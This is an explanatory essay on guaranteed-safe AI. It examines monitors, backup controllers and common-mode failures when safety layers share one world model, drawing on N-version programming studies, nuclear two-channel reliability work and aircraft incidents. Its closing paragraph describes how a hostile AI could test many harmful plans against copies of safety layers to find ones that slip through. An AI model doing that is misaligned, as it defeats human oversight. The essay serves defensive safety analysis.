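Monitors test the assumptions behind a guarantee, which answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Gopinath explains that a proof remains correct when its assumptions fail, but no longer applies to the system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that generates monitors from a verified model and proves that they correctly check whether the real system complies with the model. Ammann's 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI* suggests certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system.

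The objection is right that monitoring adds no certainty of its own. The combined system still depends on assumptions, such as accurate meters. It also needs the monitor to detect the error, the alarm to come in time and the backup to work. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of dangerous model errors, 80% of those alarms come in time, and the backup then works 98% of the time:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74

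About a quarter of the errors would still cause harm. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a safeguard can be much weaker than its good detection rate suggests.

### Harms that a backup cannot undo

A recoverability check can block an irreversible act if the model predicts the harm. For example, no backup plan can recall a virus after its release, so the check would block the release. But if the model wrongly classifies a sequence as harmless, an outbreak may be the first evidence of the error.

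The checker and the monitor can also miss slow harms. The backup might protect the power lines on a windy night by drawing on a reservoir, and leave too little water for a cold evening a week later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a similar gap in self-driving cars, where runtime checks mostly cover immediate dangers such as collisions and not whether the car can still complete its journey. A longer window would help, but as *Runtime Verification* (2026) notes, a monitor can check only the part of a run that has already happened, so its verdict may stay inconclusive.

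A monitor also can't directly check something that nobody measures. A smart meter shows that a home has lost power, but not that someone inside depends on a dialysis machine. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) shows that a monitor can sometimes infer unobserved events from assumptions. For example, it could infer that a five-hour power cut had stopped a dialysis machine with a four-hour battery, but only if someone had told the grid operator about the machine and its battery. Gopinath recommends that monitors report "unknown" when evidence is missing, so that operators don't assume everything is safe because there was no alarm.

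The design also needs a safe state to return to. A self-driving car can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway, but it can usually pull over. After a severe storm, a power grid may have no option that keeps everyone supplied. Published information is harder still, because stopping an AI after it has published instructions for making a weapon doesn't remove the copies people have saved. A checker that allowed only reversible actions would have to stop the AI from publishing anything, even harmless material such as weather forecasts.

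## When every layer depends on the same world model

A backup controller can protect the grid only if the problem that made the main controller fail doesn't make the backup fail too. The same is true of the other layers, but most of them rely on the same world model.

Suppose the model lists the northern power line as able to carry 600 megawatts (MW). Last year a contractor repaired one stretch with thinner cable, which overheats above 400 MW, and nobody updated the records. On a cold evening, while engineers have the coastal line closed for repairs, the AI proposes sending 450 MW along the northern line. In the model this leaves a wide margin, so every layer approves the plan:

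- The plan meets the universal rule against long blackouts, because no line fails in the model.
- It meets the task-specific rule about registered homes, because every home in the model keeps its power.
- A nurse who reviews simulated evenings sees every light stay on, because the simulator uses the same rating for the line.
- The checker accepts the backup controller's plan, which also sends power along the northern line.

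The cable overheats, the line fails and the city loses power. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which one shared cause makes several safeguards fail at once.

The layers share the model by design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines the safety specification in terms of the world model, so a rule about blackouts can cover only blackouts that the model predicts. Human reviewers are a partial exception, because an engineer who remembered the repair could stop the plan, but the simulated evening gives reviewers no reason to think about cables.

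### Multiplying the layers

Safety engineers often estimate how often two safeguards will fail together by multiplying their failure rates. If each fails at most once in *n* cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects objects with cameras, radar and laser sensors.

Suppose that when the world model is right, the universal rules and the reviewer each miss one harmful plan in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss a harmful plan is:

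0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose there is also a 0.01 chance that the model contains an error that defeats both. The chance becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001

This is about one in 100, or 10,000 times the first figure. Adding more layers of the same kind hardly changes it:

| Layers | All failures independent | With a 0.01 chance of an error that defeats every layer |
|---|---|---|
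| 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.010001 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.010000001 |

The third layer lowers the risk by less than one in a million, while halving the chance of the shared error would halve the risk. The total risk is the sum of violation, model and coverage risk. The shared error is part of the model risk, and adding more rules checked in the same model will not reduce it.

Layers can share other weaknesses too. If the task rules and the reviewers' map use the same register of medical equipment, neither will cover a patient who is missing from it.

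### Model errors over many steps

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a simple bound on how model errors build up. Suppose someone proves that a plan meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then:

P(the plan meets the specification in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)^*n*

For example, suppose the grid's model has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong during each five-minute period. Even with a perfect proof, the guarantee weakens quickly:

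| Length of deployment | Steps | Guaranteed chance of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 288 | 99.7% |
| 1 week | 2,016 | 98.0% |
| 30 days | 8,640 | 91.7% |
| 1 year | 105,120 | 35.0% |

The true chance is probably higher, because many model errors do no harm. Errors also tend to cluster. A model that is wrong about a gale at 6:00 will probably still be wrong at 6:05, so a year may contain fewer separate episodes than the formula implies. But a long episode can cause many plans in a row to fail, including the backup controller's.

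### Programs that fail on the same inputs

An obvious response is to have separate teams build the layers. Programmers tried a version of this, called *N-version programming*, long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. Several people write the same program independently, and the computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This works well if the programmers make different mistakes.

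Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more.

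Six of the programs never failed, and all but four gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Adding a second version of a program can do little to make a system safer. In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. A system that needed only one of them to be right would have been no safer than the Virginia program alone.

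Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot a possible arrangement when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

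The experiment was limited because most of the programmers had little professional experience and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concludes only that multiple versions may be less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests, not that they are useless.

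Programs can fail together simply because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose one evening in ten is stormy, and two safeguards each fail on 1% of stormy evenings and never on calm ones. Each fails on one evening in 1,000, so multiplying would suggest that both fail on one evening in a million. But even if their failures within storms are unrelated, the real figure is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

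This is one evening in 100,000, ten times the estimate, although neither team copied the other's mistakes.

An operator can't easily measure how often two good safeguards fail together. To be 95% confident that this happens less than once in a million plans, the operator would need about three million plans without a joint failure. At one plan every five minutes, that takes more than 28 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion about software that must almost never fail. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

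### A complex system with a simple partner

Multiplying probabilities is easier to defend in one arrangement. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) begins with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that the code was free of faults. A second system was far simpler and did not need software to work. Either system could shut down the reactor.

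Littlewood and Rushby call a system *perfect* if it will never fail in a critical way, however long people use it. Let *p*_A be the chance that the complex system fails when needed, and let *p*_B be the chance that the simple system is imperfect. Their argument has four steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, the pair cannot fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex system fails.
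3. The pair can therefore fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect.
4. Imperfection is a fact about the whole design and doesn't vary from one emergency to the next. Learning that the simple system is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether the complex system will fail today.

This gives the product rule:

P(both systems fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The rule requires a system simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect. It does not apply to two complex systems, because their failures depend on the situation, and the same situation, such as a storm, can be hard for both.

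It also treats *p*_A and *p*_B as known, when in practice people have to estimate them, and the two estimates may be linked. If the complex system fails a test, assessors may suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements, and then worry that the designers of the simple system did too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one number, *C*, and assume that both systems fail whenever a shared cause is present:

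P(both systems fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

They consider 0.00001 for *C*, 0.001 for *p*_A and 0.01 for *p*_B plausible and cautious for well-designed systems. The result is about 0.00002, half of which comes from *C*. Improving both systems until *p*_A and *p*_B were each 0.0001 would cut their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a chance of common-cause faults below 0.00001.

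Estimates for the two systems can still be linked even when one system is simple. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues keep the product rule for known probabilities but still look for ways to handle assessors whose beliefs about the two systems are related.

A formally verified plan isn't perfect in this sense, because its proof depends on the specification and the world model. A gatekeeper whose proofs are all correct can still approve the plan that overheats the northern line.

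The product rule suits a DNA synthesiser better. The complex system could be a program that predicts whether a sequence is dangerous and misses one dangerous sequence in 1,000. The simple one could be a circuit that checks each sequence against a whitelist and has a 1% chance of containing a critical flaw. If either can refuse an order, the product rule gives a 0.00001 chance that both fail. But the experts who wrote the whitelist may have believed something false about a virus, and the program may have learned the same mistake from their papers. If the chance of such a shared mistake is 0.0001, the total rises to about 0.00011, nearly all of it from the shared mistake.

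A simple backup that can only switch things off is less useful for a power grid. A circuit breaker that disconnects an overheating line would protect the northern cable, but the city would still lose power.

### Where verified software goes wrong

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved them correct with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay coordinated. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, and some invalidated the guarantees the developers had proved.

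The verified components relied on assumptions that turned out to be false. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects verified code to the rest of the computer. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, an email to a list for safety engineers, quotes a more encouraging result from the same study. Fonseca and colleagues had found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, after more than eight months that included a search specifically for such bugs.

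They also contrasted this with known bugs in unverified systems, whose protocols did contain errors. Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with software checked by other methods for the same money. The objection is reasonable against a claim that formal proof is the best use of an engineer's time, but it doesn't affect the finding that the proofs worked and the assumptions around them failed.

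Teaching notes on the paper, MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list some of those assumptions. A verified program may rely on an unverified operating system to send its messages. Its specification may also be too weak, for example by leaving open whether the system can carry out a request twice. Similarly, if the software that passes plans to a grid's power stations converts the units wrongly, the stations will receive a different plan from the one every layer approved.

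The problem persists in newer software that starts from a formal design. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs based on Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping several computers' records identical. Raft has a formal specification, but the programs were not verified. The article, from a company that sells software testing, credits the specification with preventing many more bugs, but warns that the code is only as solid as the assumptions of whoever wrote it, whether a person or an AI.

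These findings make the shared error of 0.01 in the earlier calculation more worrying. Better AI provers will reduce mistakes in proofs, but Fonseca and colleagues found mistakes outside the proofs, in parts that several layers of a safety system may share.

### Making the layers fail differently

A sound over-approximation reduces the chance of a shared error. If the engineers had assumed that any line might carry a third less than its recorded capacity, the model would have limited the northern line to 400 MW, and the gatekeeper would have blocked the plan. But the same assumption would have lowered the limit on every other line by a third, and the engineers would have needed a reason to doubt the records before making it. Over-approximation only helps with quantities that someone treats as uncertain, so a wide range for wind speed doesn't protect against an error in a line's recorded capacity.

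Critics sometimes conclude that the world is too complicated for any model to be good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI could carry out an elaborate takeover only if the world were predictable enough to plan for, so accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker because it suggests that a dangerous AI could have an accurate model, while the gatekeeper needs one that people have and can check.

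The verifier could also test each plan against several rival models and approve it only if it passes in all of them. Suppose three models each have a 0.01 chance of a dangerous error. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only once in a million times. But all three might take the lines' ratings from the same records. If those records cause a tenth of each model's errors, the chance that all three are wrong is about:

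0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

This is 1,000 times worse than the independent figure but still ten times better than a single model. Doing better requires models that draw on different sources. For example, one could use the official ratings, and another could use each line's measured temperature to estimate how much it can carry. The drawback, as with multiple specifications, is that each extra model can block a safe plan.

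AI could make rival world models much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program, because language models have cut the cost. Researchers first proposed the method in 1978, but for most of the time since then, its cost had largely limited interest to safety-critical systems. However, a hundred world models written by one AI may all contain a mistake that AI tends to make, and different AIs trained on similar data may share mistakes too. Different kinds of reviewer can also overlap, as the people and the automated check did in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands.

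Separate teams help most when their work differs. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, all written by the same person, so anything that person misunderstood could appear in all three. In another project, engineers mathematically compared two independent specifications before anyone wrote the programs, so they could find mistakes that only one specification contained.

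Knight and Leveson also recommend copying hardware designers, who look for causes that could disable several components at once and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. Grid engineers could do the same by asking which single wrong fact would defeat each pair of layers. For example, a wrong rating for the northern line would defeat both the universal rules and the simulated evenings, so somebody could inspect the cable.

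Some rules can be verified without a world model. At the most ambitious level of world modelling in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the verifier has no model and proves that a rule holds in every possible world. This is feasible for some rules about the AI's own outputs. For example, a checker can confirm that a plan contains exactly 200 numbers, each within a fixed range, without using any facts about electricity. Such a rule wouldn't protect the northern line, because the danger there depends on a fact about the cable. But it would still work if the world model were wrong, so it is a valuable addition to rules that depend on the model.

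### Sensors that the AI's model does not control

What a monitor measures can matter more than how sophisticated its analysis is. A temperature sensor on the northern line would show that the cable was overheating, regardless of its recorded rating. A monitor that only compared the line's load with the model's predictions would raise no alarm, because the load would be 450 MW, as predicted.

Littlewood and Rushby reach a similar conclusion about aircraft. They warn that a monitor may share sensors with the system it watches, and their formula includes a separate term for failures of shared equipment. They also advise having the monitor check something closer to safety itself than the requirements of individual components, because software usually meets those requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves.

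In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two of its four engines. The tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The computer it used was generating the right commands but could not send them to the pumps.

The aircraft also had an independent device that measured the fuel and could warn of low levels. However, the warning computer ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count them as failed. The aircraft's other computers all used the same faulty criterion for whether a computer was healthy. The crew noticed the problem and landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

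Independent monitors can also be wrong. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls and rolled so fast that a monitor flagged accurate sensor readings as implausible. This triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, but its designers had assumed that a passenger aircraft would never roll that fast. Littlewood and Rushby therefore say that engineers should judge a monitored quantity by how reliably it indicates danger, even if they can prove that the monitor's software is perfect.

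The temperature sensor needs the same scrutiny, because it may be in the wrong place on a line many kilometres long or give too little warning. But it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the records, and the other layers lack that independence.

### Is guaranteed-safe AI one slice or several?

Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Readers of Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disagreed about whether the comparison fits.

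One commenter thought guaranteed-safe AI was a Swiss cheese approach, because it supplies some slices without trying to solve the whole problem. The commenter added that the name is therefore wrong, since "guaranteed" doesn't suggest a method with holes. Someone, apparently Ammann, replied that they didn't think of the approach that way. This surprised the commenter, who noted that Ammann's essay says the approach is no panacea and argued that anything short of a panacea must be Swiss cheese. Another reader suggested that guaranteed-safe AI may not be Swiss cheese in itself but can still be one slice in a larger collection of safety methods.

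That distinction fits the northern line well. A wrong rating puts a hole in the same place in the universal rules, the task rules and the simulated evenings, so these three slices are close to being one for errors in the world model. They are still separate for other errors, since a universal rule can catch a hazard that the grid's engineers forgot.

The commenter also said that what matters is how quickly a collection of methods can add slices and how uncorrelated those slices are. Proofs about each component and each connection between components would confine the remaining errors to the model gap and the coverage gap, and the commenter expected the engineering for those proofs to be straightforward. Confining the errors would make them easier to look for, although Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that the connections need as much attention as the components. It would also leave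 the errors in the places that the layers share.

Independent layers protect much better against accidents than against a hostile AI that searches for plans they all miss. Suppose two independent layers together miss one harmful plan in a million. An AI that could privately test ten million harmful plans against copies of both layers would find about ten that pass, and could then propose one of those. Operators can make this search harder by keeping at least one layer that the AI can't copy or practise against, and by investigating rejected plans instead of just asking for new ones.
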